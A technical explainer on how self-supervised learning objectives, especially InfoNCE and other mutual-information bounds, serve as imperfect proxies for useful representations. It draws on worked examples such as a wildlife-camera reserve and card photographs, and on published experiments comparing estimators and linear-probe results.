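# Self-supervised learning objectives as proxies: when maximising an estimate misses what was intended

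## What self-supervised objectives measure and what their users want

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In supervised learning, people label the data, for example by marking a photograph as a fox or a review as favourable. In self-supervised learning, a program makes both the question and the answer from the data. It might hide a word in a sentence and train the network to predict it, or rotate a photograph and train the network to predict the angle. Training for large language models and many image models begins this way. Self-supervised learning is a branch of unsupervised learning, the general name for learning without labels. According to Lao (2026) in *Position*, self-supervised methods differ from classical ones such as clustering because they explicitly construct a training signal from the data.

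Self-supervised learning trains a model on a pretext task, such as telling which way up a photograph goes, whose answers come from the data itself. The task serves only to train the encoder, the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called its representation. (Some encoders produce a set of vectors, one for each patch of an image.) Users care about the downstream task, the job they later use the trained model for, such as sorting X-rays or outlining the cars in a street scene. Designers of pretext tasks hope that a network can't do them well without learning things that are useful elsewhere. For example, a network that reliably sets photographs upright has probably learned something about trees, faces and horizons.

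Labelling data takes money and expert time, while unlabelled data is nearly free. In *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) give the example of medicine, where labels are expensive and people may not know the eventual task in advance. They also note that self-supervised image models have matched, and sometimes beaten, models trained with labels on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Self-supervised training therefore often produces models that are useful for later tasks, as its users hope, but the training score does not directly measure that usefulness, so a better score does not guarantee a more useful model.

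### Four families of objective

Contrastive objectives compare views, which are altered or partial versions of an input. For example, two views might be crops from the same photograph of a fox in snow. The first crop is compared with the second and with thirty-one crops from other photographs, called negatives. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is small when the first crop's vector is closer to the second's than to any negative's. SimCLR, a well-known method from 2020, works this way and also randomly changes the crops' colour and blur. Its loss is a form of InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss.

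Joint-embedding objectives without negatives drop the thirty-one others. The two fox crops should get the same vector, and that is all the comparison there is. Taken alone, this has a perfect and useless solution: an encoder that maps every photograph to one and the same vector, a failure that goes by the name of collapse. The objective therefore needs a second part. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the usual structure as one term that rewards agreement and another that rules out agreement on a constant. A clean version, which Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Contextures*, is to minimise

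$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(a)-f(a')\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}[f(a)] = I,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, and $a$ and $a'$ are two views of one input. The constraint forces every coordinate of the vector to vary from input to input and to stay uncorrelated with the other coordinates. VICReg, one method of this family, replaces the hard constraint with penalties. Others, such as BYOL and SimSiam, avoid collapse through an asymmetry between the two branches of the network that process the two views.

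Reconstruction objectives hide part of the input and train the network to restore it. For example, blank patches cover most of the fox photograph, the network predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The masked autoencoder, from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), is the best-known image method of this kind.

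Next-token prediction is the objective behind most language models. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss over a text is

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If a language model gives "road" a probability of one quarter after "the fox crossed the", and the next word is "road", the loss at that point is 2 bits. People often use the predictor itself to write, rather than a representation it has learned. They then want its text to be good and true, among other things, but the loss formula has no term for either quality.

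### Why nobody trains on the goal itself

The goal of a spam filter is easy to state, since it should make few mistakes on next week's email. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes the objective of classification as conceptually obvious, but the training objective of representation learning as far from the ultimate one, which is typically a predictor that somebody will build later. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) places proving a precisely stated theorem at the opposite extreme from representation learning, because the training criterion and the desired outcome coincide if a sound proof checker determines success. No comparable checker exists for an encoder meant for unknown future tasks.

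Raw pixels keep all the information in an image, but people want encoders because raw pixels are awkward to use. Bengio and colleagues advised separating as many of the underlying factors (light, shape, material) as possible and discarding as little as is practical, because it is hard to tell beforehand which factors will matter. They left open how to turn that advice into a training criterion, and thirteen years later Zhai and colleagues still called the target of representation learning unclear.

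Their own theory supplies part of an answer. They treat a representation as something an encoder learns from the association between an input and a "context", which may be a second view, a label or a neighbouring data point. For tasks compatible with the context, roughly those whose answer is preserved in going from input to context, they identify which encoder has the smallest worst-case error. An encoder built for one incompatible task can do well on it, but any encoder of a given size does badly on some equally incompatible task. Somebody therefore has to decide which tasks to favour by choosing the context.

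Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, make the choice visible for agreement between views. They show that the best $r$-dimensional encoder, under a constraint like the one above, keeps the $r$ functions of the input that change least from one view to the other. A yes-or-no task survives to the extent that its expected answer, as a function of the input, is a combination of those functions. If $\beta_j$ is the overlap between that answer and the $j$-th most stable function, the surviving part is

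$$B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2,$$

which is 0 when the representation holds nothing of the task and 1 when it holds all of it. Their plain example is a set of face photographs with randomly altered colours. An encoder trained on them might preserve whether a person is smiling and lose the colour of the hair. The objective contains no mention of smiles or hair. Whoever decided to alter the colours settled the matter, perhaps without noticing.

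Lao argues more broadly that unlabelled data is full of such decisions. For example, a photographer centres the tiger, and a web search for cups returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. So the goal does influence training, but indirectly, through the choice of data and views.

Bengio and colleagues make the general assumption that some of the factors that explain the inputs also explain much of the later answers, so features that are good for modelling the inputs tend to help predict the answers. This is a respectable reason to expect self-supervised pretraining to help with later tasks. When the assumption fails, pretraining can give worse results than no pretraining at all, a problem that *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) discusses under the name "pretext task misalignment". *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based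 Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) shows by example that, within one fixed procedure, a score that ignores the task can rank one pretraining dataset above another even though the lower-ranked dataset serves a particular task better. The paper grants that such scores can still correlate with usefulness wherever most of the structure in the data occurs together with the part the task needs.

### From the goal to the trained network

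Self-supervised learning involves an intended goal, a target quantity, a loss and a found solution, and each can fail to match the one before it. The intended goal is what the people training the model want. The target quantity is a mathematical stand-in for that goal, such as the likelihood of a text or mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The loss is the estimate of the target quantity that the computer calculates from a finite batch of data. The found solution is the particular network that training produces.

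Suppose a nature reserve has 512 automatic cameras and millions of unlabelled photographs. Its ecologists want an encoder for future questions, which they can't fully predict but which will certainly include species and injuries. There are 16 species, and an animal is either injured or healthy. For simplicity, assume that every combination of camera, species and health is equally common, and that every crop reveals all three. The camera is identifiable from a faint tint that its lens leaves on the picture. The engineers choose the mutual information between the vectors of two crops of one photograph as their target quantity, and they train with a contrastive loss that uses 32 candidates. Three possible encoders compare as follows.

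| What the encoder records | True mutual information | Best estimate from 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 9 bits | 4.94 bits |
| Species and injury only | 5 bits | 4.19 bits |
| Camera, species and injury | 14 bits | 5.00 bits |

The goal and the target quantity rank the first two rows differently. The camera contributes nine bits because 512 is $2^9$, while species and injury together contribute five bits, four for species and one for injury. An ecologist would choose the encoder that records species and injury, but the target quantity ranks it last. More data or computing power would not help, because the calculation is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the general point that such a failure can persist with no estimation error and no optimisation error. They also insist that a proxy, the measurable score that stands in for the goal, consists of a loss together with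 a data distribution. A cow detector that has only seen cows on grass may fail on sand, even if its loss is sensible. Similarly, if only one animal in a hundred on the reserve is injured, injury contributes 0.08 bits, and an encoder that ignores it scores almost as well as one that records it.

The camera-only encoder and the encoder that records everything differ by five bits in the true value of the target quantity, but by only 0.06 bits in the loss. An estimate from 32 candidates cannot exceed $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and the camera-only encoder already comes close to that limit because a batch of 32 seldom contains a second crop from the same camera.

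Even so, the encoder that records everything has the lowest loss of the three, and a perfect optimiser would choose it. Real training changes the network's weights in small steps and stops when time or money runs out. The tint, which shows in almost any patch of pixels, is easier to detect than the difference between a stoat and a weasel. Once the encoder has learned the tint, little loss remains to drive further learning, so training may well end at the camera-only encoder even though a solution with lower loss exists. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that real systems have two gaps: the trained system does not satisfy its learning objective, as in this example, and the objective is at best a proxy for the true goal.

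The remedies also differ. Larger batches raise the maximum value the estimate can reach, and longer training may bring the network closer to the lowest loss, but identifying the camera still contributes more bits than identifying the species. To change that, engineers must change the views, for instance by randomly shifting the colours of each crop so that the tint no longer identifies the matching crop. The encoder may then discard the colour information an ecologist needs to tell which hares have turned white for the winter.

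Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. The law has several variants, and the reserve's problems may not all be instances of it. For example, the ceiling on the estimate exists before anyone trains a model.

### The linear probe and its limits

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers most often use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, collect labelled examples of some task, and train a linear classifier on the representations. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the squared-error form that suits theory, the probe's error for an encoder $f$ and a task with answers $y$ is

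$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top f(x) + b - y)^2\big].$$

Balestriero and colleagues say the test is popular because it takes little compute, resembles the way people use features in practice, and gives a result that depends heavily on the representation, since the classifier can do so little by itself.

A low linear-probe score may mean that the information is absent, or only that a linear classifier cannot extract it. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) uses three tests to distinguish these cases. A linear probe measures whether the information is linearly accessible. A small non-linear network on top of the frozen encoder measures whether the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can miss. Fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder on the new task, measures how good a starting point the pretrained weights are. *Masked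 Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* describes linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy as largely uncorrelated, and *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) warns that the two can rank methods differently, since some encoders extract useful features that are not linearly separable.

Results also depend on the format of the test. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) points out that a standard probe, which reads one vector for the whole image, suits many pretraining methods poorly. A stronger probe doesn't fully solve this, because its score reflects the fitted probe as well as the representation. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) repeats this caution from earlier work.

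More fundamentally, a probe needs a labelled task, but the goal was to help with tasks that nobody had specified. Most probes test image classification. In *Probing the State of the Art*, Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019) found that models that do poorly at linear classification can do well at more complex tasks, such as locating an activity in time within a video, and vice versa. A probe is therefore also a proxy, though a better-informed one than the loss. At the reserve, a species probe would expose the camera-only encoder, because its accuracy would be no better than a random guess among sixteen. But the same probe would give a perfect score to an encoder that recorded the species and nothing about injuries.

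## What the InfoNCE loss estimates

For the reserve's encoder that recorded everything, the true mutual information was 14 bits, but the best InfoNCE estimate from 32 candidates was only 5 bits. InfoNCE is related to mutual information, but it measures a smaller quantity with a fixed maximum, and its value depends on how engineers pick the candidates. Researchers have nonetheless often described training with InfoNCE as maximising mutual information.

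### Mutual information

The mutual information of two variables $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The fraction, written $r(x,y)$, compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose somebody draws a random card from a full pack and photographs it twice. Let $X$ be the suit in the first photograph and $Y$ the suit in the second. Both photographs show hearts with probability 1/4, but two unrelated photographs would both show hearts with probability 1/16, so $r=4$. The other matching pairs also give $r=4$, and mismatches never happen, so the mutual information is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If the second photograph is so blurred that it shows only whether the card is red or black, $r$ falls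 to 2 for every combination that can occur, and the mutual information falls to 1 bit. For unrelated variables, $r$ is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

The idea of training a network to maximise this quantity goes back to Ralph Linsker of IBM, who called it "infomax". His *Self-Organization in a Perceptual Network* (1988) proposed that a layer of a network should use whichever of its allowed mappings makes its output most informative about its input. His earlier *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* specified that the layer works under constraints and with some noise. Without such limits, a layer could maximise the quantity by copying its input. In simple models with correlated inputs, Linsker found that the principle produced centre-surround cells, which respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings.

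Most recent methods compare two views instead of an input and an output. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trace this approach back at least to Becker and Hinton (1992). They show that the representations of two views never share more information with each other than they jointly hold about the whole input. Raising the shared information therefore raises a lower bound on Linsker's quantity. The shared information is also easier to estimate, because the representations are usually much smaller than the images.

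Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE for a prediction task. Their network turns every 10 milliseconds of speech into a vector, summarises the vectors so far, and learns to pick out the vectors that come next from a set that includes others. They avoided predicting the sound itself because most of the detail in a signal is of little use. They point out that an image may hold thousands of bits, while a label with 1,024 possible values holds ten. A linear probe on the trained network identified 64.6% of speech sounds, compared with 39.7% for standard hand-designed features and 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on labels.

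In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues presented Deep InfoMax, which went back to pairing an image with its own representation. When they maximised the estimated information between the whole image and a vector of 64 numbers, a small classifier using that vector correctly labelled 43% of the images in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they averaged the estimate over patches of the image instead, accuracy rose to 65–69%, depending on the estimator. Their explanation is that an encoder with limited room can fill it with pixel noise and still score well on the whole-image estimate, but noise from one patch adds nothing to the information shared with the other patches.

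Hjelm and colleagues note that they wanted to maximise mutual information and did not need its precise value. That is reasonable as long as the estimate rises whenever the true value does.

### InfoNCE as a guessing game

InfoNCE comes from a game that starts with a true pair, such as two photographs of one card. The player sees the first photograph, $x$, and $K$ candidates for its partner. The real partner is hidden among $K-1$ photographs of cards drawn independently from other packs. The player has to say how likely each candidate is to be the partner.

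Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. If candidate $i$ is the partner, then $y_i$ came from $p(y\mid x)$ and all the others came from $p(y)$. Dividing the probability of each such arrangement by the factor they have in common, $\prod_j p(y_j)$, leaves $p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)$, which is $r(x,y_i)$. So

$$P(\text{candidate } i \text{ is the partner})=\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x,y_j)}.$$

A network does not know $r$. It uses a critic $f(x,y)$, a function that scores how well two views match, and puts $e^{f}$ in place of $r$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true partner, here $y_1$:

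$$L_K=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

A player who knows nothing gives every candidate $1/K$ and has a loss of $\log K$. The estimate of mutual information is the improvement on that player:

$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\log K-L_K\le I(X;Y).$$

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the inequality using an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues gave the first proof without that approximation in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

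$I_{\text{NCE}}$ can't exceed $\log K$, because a probability is at most 1 and its negative logarithm is therefore at least 0. For the batches of 128 that Tschannen and colleagues used, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. Neither a better critic nor more training can raise it, because identifying one position out of 128 takes only 7 bits of information.

The estimate is usually below even the ceiling. In the card game with four candidates, the mutual information and the ceiling, $\log_2 4$, are both 2 bits. Even a perfect player averages less than this, because each of the three wrong candidates has a one-in-four chance of showing the right suit. With $m$ accidental matches, the player's best strategy is to divide the probability equally among the $m+1$ matching candidates, which loses $\log_2(m+1)$ bits. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 accidental matches are 27/64, 27/64, 9/64 and 1/64, so the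 average loss is 0.68 bits and the estimate is 1.32 bits.

Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that an estimator that was always wrong by the same factor would still be useful for maximisation. But the error of InfoNCE grows with the quantity it estimates, which is why its estimates for the reserve's camera-only encoder and the one that recorded everything barely differed.

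### A bound with no ceiling

The NWJ bound, which carries the initials of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the ceiling. For any positive number $u$, $\log u\le u-1$ (with natural logarithms). Let $s(x,y)$ be a network's guess at $r(x,y)$ and put $u=s/r$. Rearranging gives

$$\log r\ \ge\ \log s+1-\frac{s}{r}.$$

Now average over true pairs. The left side becomes the mutual information. In the last term, dividing by $r$ turns an average over true pairs into an average over unrelated pairs, so

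$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ 1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[\log s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated pairs}}[s].$$

The two sides are equal if $s=r$. In the usual notation, the critic is $f=1+\log s$. The formula does not depend on the number of candidates, and with a perfect critic the estimate is correct on average.

The last term makes this estimate impractical to train on. For the encoder with 14 bits, or 9.7 nats, a perfect critic's value is $2^{14}=16{,}384$ for two crops that agree on camera, species and health, and zero for all others. Only one in 16,384 pairs of unrelated crops agrees, so a batch of 128 such pairs nearly always contains no agreement. The last term is then zero, and the estimate is 10.7 nats, which is one nat too high. About once in 128 batches, a single pair agrees. The last term is then $16{,}384/128=128$, and the estimate is minus 117 nats. The estimates average out to the right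 answer, but they vary too much from batch to batch.

Song and Ermon prove that this is general. Even with the perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from $n$ unrelated pairs is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(X;Y)}-1}{n},$$

so keeping it steady takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. InfoNCE has low variance but needs batches of about $e^{I(X;Y)}$ to keep its bias small, so the choice between the two bounds does not escape the exponential cost.

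Poole and colleagues compared the bounds on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, for which they could calculate the true mutual information. With the best possible critic, NWJ was right on average but varied widely when the mutual information was large and the batch small. InfoNCE varied little but levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size. They also built a family of bounds between the two, with a ceiling of $\log(K/\alpha)$ for an adjustable $\alpha$. Some of these had a smaller total error than either NWJ or InfoNCE, but none had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

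Song and Ermon also tested estimators on properties that any measure of information should have. One is additivity, which means that the estimate for photographs of two independent cards should be twice the estimate for photographs of one. InfoNCE with four candidates fails this test because it cannot exceed 2 bits, and the correct value for two cards is 4 bits. On images, none of the estimators passed every test, and those that use a critic to separate true pairs from unrelated ones did badly on additivity when the mutual information was high.

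### The limit on any guaranteed lower bound

One might hope for a cleverer bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a large class of them can't exist. Consider any method that turns $N$ samples into a number and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that the number is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, whatever distribution the samples actually come from, and for $N\ge 50$, the number will with probability at least 96% be no greater than

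$$2\ln N+5 \text{ nats}.$$

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Suppose that no value occurs twice among $N$ samples of $X$. Then $X$ may have infinitely many possible values, or only some multiple of $N^2$, since $N$ draws from that many would seldom repeat either. In the second case, the entropy of $X$ (the information needed to specify its value) is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. The samples look the same in both cases, so a method whose guarantee covers every distribution has to allow for the mutual information being within that limit.

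With a million samples, one can therefore certify at most about 33 nats of mutual information, and certifying 100 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. More computing power does not raise this limit. The proof also contradicts a published claim that MINE, another neural estimator, needs only a polynomial number of samples. McAllester and Stratos found the mistake in the derivation of that claim.

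The theorem does not apply to bounds that assume something about the distribution, or to estimators that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator of the second kind. They write mutual information as the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy of $X$ given $Y$, and estimate each with the prediction loss of a trained model, much as a language model's loss estimates the entropy of text. Each loss is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. In their synthetic experiments, the estimator still did better than the existing lower bounds. The theorem explains only part of InfoNCE's shortfall, because $N$ counts all the samples, while $K$ counts only the candidates in one round of the game, so averaging over even a million rounds does not raise the $\log K$ ceiling.

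### What InfoNCE measures exactly

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, identified the quantity that InfoNCE equals when its critic is perfect. Let $P_z$ be the distribution of all the photographs in a game whose true partner is in position $z$, and let $M$ be the average of the $K$ distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$. The quantity is the $K$-way Jensen–Shannon divergence,

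$$\frac1K\sum_{z=1}^{K}D(P_z\,\|\,M),$$

where $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under $P$ of $\log(P/Q)$. It measures how easily one can tell the $K$ positions apart, which is what the player is trying to do.

Mutual information uses a different comparison. Let $Q$ be the distribution of a game with no partner in it at all, only unrelated photographs. Then $I(X;Y)=D(P_z\,\|\,Q)$ for every $z$, and a line of algebra gives

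$$\frac1K\sum_{z=1}^{K}D(P_z\,\|\,M)=I(X;Y)-D(M\,\|\,Q).$$

The subtracted term is positive unless the two views are unrelated. So for related views, the InfoNCE estimate stays below the mutual information with any finite number of candidates, even if $\log K$ is far above the mutual information.

Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for the most that InfoNCE can reach if the true divergence is $D$ bits:

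$$D-\log_2\!\left(\frac{2^{D}-1}{K}+1\right).$$

For $D=2$ and $K=4$ the logarithm is $\log_2 1.75=0.81$, which leaves 1.19 bits. For $K=64$ it is 0.07, which leaves 1.93 bits. These figures are slightly below the true maxima. The card game also has a divergence of 2 bits, and a perfect player reaches 1.32 bits with four candidates and 1.97 with 64. The formula would be exact for the cards if the wrong candidates' values of $r$ averaged 1 in every batch, but that average varies between batches, which lowers the average loss. The conclusion still holds, because the shortfall $D(M\,\|\,Q)$ is positive in any case.

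The InfoNCE critic learns $r$ only up to an arbitrary factor that may depend on $x$, so we cannot bypass the loss by reading $r$ off the trained critic and averaging $\log r$ over true pairs. For example, if the critic multiplies its scores for every candidate by 1,000 whenever $x$ is a heart, the probabilities in the game stay the same, so training does nothing to prevent it.

The remedy that Ryu and colleagues propose, InfoNCE-anchor, adds one more possible answer: that none of the candidates is the partner. Some games really have no partner, and the model's probabilities become

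$$P(\text{none})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_j s(x,y_j)},\qquad P(i)=\frac{s(x,y_i)}{\nu+\sum_j s(x,y_j)},$$

where $\nu$ is a positive constant that sets how often such games occur. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would now make "none" far too improbable, and the loss would rise. The only critic with the lowest loss is $s=r$, and averaging its logarithm over true pairs gives an estimate with no ceiling at $\log K$. In exchange it gives up the guarantee of being a lower bound, so the theorem of McAllester and Stratos doesn't apply to it.

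Tests of the anchored version of InfoNCE used Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits and vectors computed from film reviews, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. With the batches of 64 used in these tests, ordinary InfoNCE can't give an estimate above 6 bits. The anchored version followed the true values more closely than any other estimator tested. It was also the best at predicting which proteins interact, a task that needs $r$ itself for each pair. It is clearly a better estimator, but it did not improve the representations that contrastive training produces.

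### When the candidates are not independent

Every result so far assumes that the wrong candidates are independent draws from $p(y)$. The blurred photographs, for example, share 1 bit with the sharp ones. If the organiser always picks wrong candidates of the opposite colour, the player finds the partner every time. The loss is then zero and the estimate is $\log_2 K$, which is 2 bits with four candidates and 7 bits with 128. The true value is still 1 bit, so the estimate is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information.

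Tschannen and colleagues trace the proof's failure to a step which assumes that $y_i$ shares the same amount of information with the whole batch of $x$'s as with its own partner. This is true if the other $x$'s are irrelevant to $y_i$, but not if the members of a batch have something in common. They prove that InfoNCE is then in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. In their demonstration, each pair of numbers is the sum of a component shared by the whole batch and a component of its own. The two numbers have a correlation of only 0.2 over all batches, which makes the true mutual information 0.02 nats, but a correlation of 0.9 within a batch. InfoNCE and NWJ both gave estimates above the true value. With independent pairs, both stayed below it.

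Published methods routinely break the assumption that wrong candidates are drawn independently, and doing so sometimes improves results. Van den Oord and colleagues varied the source of the wrong candidates in their speech experiments. Drawing them from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, the choice closest to independence, gave the lowest probe accuracy, 57.3%. Accuracy rose to 64.6% when candidates could also come from the same recording, and to 65.5% when all of them came from the same speaker. A likely reason is that the network can identify the correct candidate by voice alone when the others come from different speakers, but has to use what the person is saying when all the candidates share a voice.

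The engineers at the reserve could do the same by taking all the wrong candidates from the camera that took the original photograph. The tint would then not help find the partner. The target quantity would become the information that two crops share beyond the identity of the camera. That is 5 bits instead of 14, all of them about species and injury.

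## Why better mutual information estimates do not give better representations

Tschannen and colleagues found on a small problem that encoders whose representations share more information do not necessarily do better on downstream tasks, and that a tighter estimate of mutual information does not necessarily train a better encoder. If contrastive learning works because it maximises mutual information, more shared information and tighter estimates should both have helped.

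### Experiments on half-images

The researchers used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half horizontally, gave the top half to one encoder and the bottom half to another, and trained both to maximise the InfoNCE or NWJ estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. They then trained a linear probe to classify the digit from the representation of the top half alone. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate, and ordinary networks trained with labels reach about 94%.

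The first encoders were invertible, meaning the input can be calculated exactly from the output. Invertible changes don't alter mutual information. For example, two photographs of a card share the same information whether the suits appear as symbols or numbers. So every setting of these encoders' weights gave the same true mutual information, and no other encoder could have given more. A perfect estimator would have been useless for training because it would have returned the same number for any weights. But the actual estimates rose during training, and so did the probe's accuracy.

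The critic probably explains this. It was bilinear, $f(x,y)=x^\top W y$, so it could only compute a weighted sum of products of entries from the two vectors. Information that took a more complex function to extract could not improve its score. To raise the estimate, training had to put the information in a form that a very simple function could use, which also made it easier for a linear probe to use.

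Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make digits hard for a linear classifier to recognise, this time without using an information estimate. They alternated between training the classifier and changing the encoder so that the classifier would give all ten digits the same probability. The encoder began as nearly a plain copy of the pixels, which gave an accuracy of about 85%. Accuracy then fell well below that, even though the encoder's mutual information stayed at the maximum throughout.

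One of their thought experiments shows the same thing without any training. PNG compresses images without losing information, so the PNG files of two half-images share exactly as much information as the half-images do. But a linear classifier would probably do worse with the raw bits of the file than with the pixels, because a bit's position in a compressed file, unlike a pixel's position, doesn't correspond to a fixed spot in the picture.

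These encoders could not lose information. In the next experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used a network that could be invertible or not, and that again began by nearly copying its input. They also added faint random noise to each image, the same in both halves. Because both halves contain the noise, it counts as shared information, and only an encoder that keeps it can maximise the true mutual information. As before, the estimate and the accuracy both rose, but the network became steadily harder to invert. They measured this with the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that input changes of the same size can have on the output. If the number is finite, no information is strictly lost, but if it is large, some input changes affect the output far less than others. The encoders were damping the noise, which is sensible for recognising digits but the opposite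 of what maximising mutual information requires.

Comparing critics directly tests whether tighter bounds help, since a more flexible critic can get closer to the ideal one. Tschannen and colleagues compared the bilinear critic with two others. One passed each vector through a small network before taking their inner product, and the other was a small network that took both vectors as input together. This last critic gave the highest NWJ estimate, and so the tightest bound, but the encoders trained with it barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the loosest bound and the best encoders. A flexible critic can probably do the untangling itself, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to change.

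Finally, they held the estimate fixed by training encoders to reach a set value, 2 or 4 nats, and penalising deviations in either direction. At the same value, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, gave clearly better accuracy than a fully connected network of about the same size. Both designs reach about 94% when they learn from labels, so general ability does not explain the difference.

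Tschannen and colleagues concluded that maximising mutual information is not sufficient for good representations, but left open whether it is necessary. Many encoders have equally high mutual information, and the estimator's bias and the architecture determine which of them training produces. The bias helped in these experiments, because with a perfect estimator the invertible encoder would have stayed at roughly the accuracy of raw pixels.

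All of this depends on measuring quality with a linear probe. A sufficiently powerful classifier could undo an invertible encoder's scrambling, because the encoder preserves all the information. Tschannen and colleagues reply that relying on such a classifier would defeat the purpose of the representation, which is to help models learn later tasks from little data.

### A more accurate estimator on photographs

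The earlier comparison used handwritten digits, which are easy, and the estimators of 2019, which were poor. In 2025, Ryu and colleagues repeated it with their anchored version of InfoNCE, which had tracked the true mutual information more closely than any rival. They trained the same network with several objectives on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and then fitted linear probes.

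| Objective | What a perfect critic learns | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | $r$, up to an arbitrary factor | 65.98% |
| InfoNCE-anchor | $r$ | 65.74% |
| Chi-squared | $r$ | 65.59% |
| Jensen–Shannon | $r$ | 61.69% |
| Spherical score | $r$ | 4.33% |

Here $r$ is again the ratio of how often two views occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Accurate estimation brought no gain, although the information view would lead us to expect one. The gap of 0.24 points between the first two rows is too small to show that accurate estimation does harm. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the arbitrary factor that makes InfoNCE a poor estimator is either nearly constant in practice or irrelevant to the representation.

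Four of the objectives in the table have the same ideal critic, but their encoders range from 4% to almost 66%. Ryu and colleagues attribute the Jensen–Shannon objective's weak result to judging one candidate at a time instead of comparing many, and the spherical score's failure to how training proceeds under it. We can therefore predict little about the encoder that training will produce from what an objective would estimate at its optimum.

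### Exact information about the wrong thing

An objective can give poor results because the quantity it maximises is badly estimated or because it is the wrong quantity to maximise. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ruled out the first cause by assuming that one can calculate mutual information exactly and find the encoders that maximise it. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state of its surroundings. They call a representation sufficient if it gives different codes to any two states in which some action differs in long-term value. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximises it is sufficient.

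With $Z_t$ for the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the action, they compared three objectives from the literature:

- forward information, $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)$, between the next state and the present state and action together;
- state-only information, $I(Z_{t+k};Z_t)$, which leaves the action out;
- inverse information, $I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$, which is how much a later state reveals about the action.

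Only forward information is sufficient for every possible reward. The counterexample to state-only information has four states, which can be pictured as rooms in a building. In room A, the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the cellar. In room B, the doors are reversed. From the kitchen or the cellar, the left door leads to A and the right door to B. The agent wants to reach the kitchen, and the training data come from somebody who chose doors at random.

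If the encoder records the room, the uncertainty about the next room is 2 bits, and knowing the present room reduces it to 1 bit, so the state-only information is 1 bit. If the encoder instead gives A and B the same code, the uncertainty about the next code is 1.5 bits, and knowing the present code reduces it to 0.5 bits, so the information is again 1 bit. Both encoders maximise the objective, but an agent that can't tell A from B finds the kitchen only half the time. In the counterexample of Rakelly and colleagues, too, planning with the merged states achieved half the best possible return. Forward information distinguishes the two encoders, since it is 2 bits for the one that records the room and 1 bit for the one that merges A and B.

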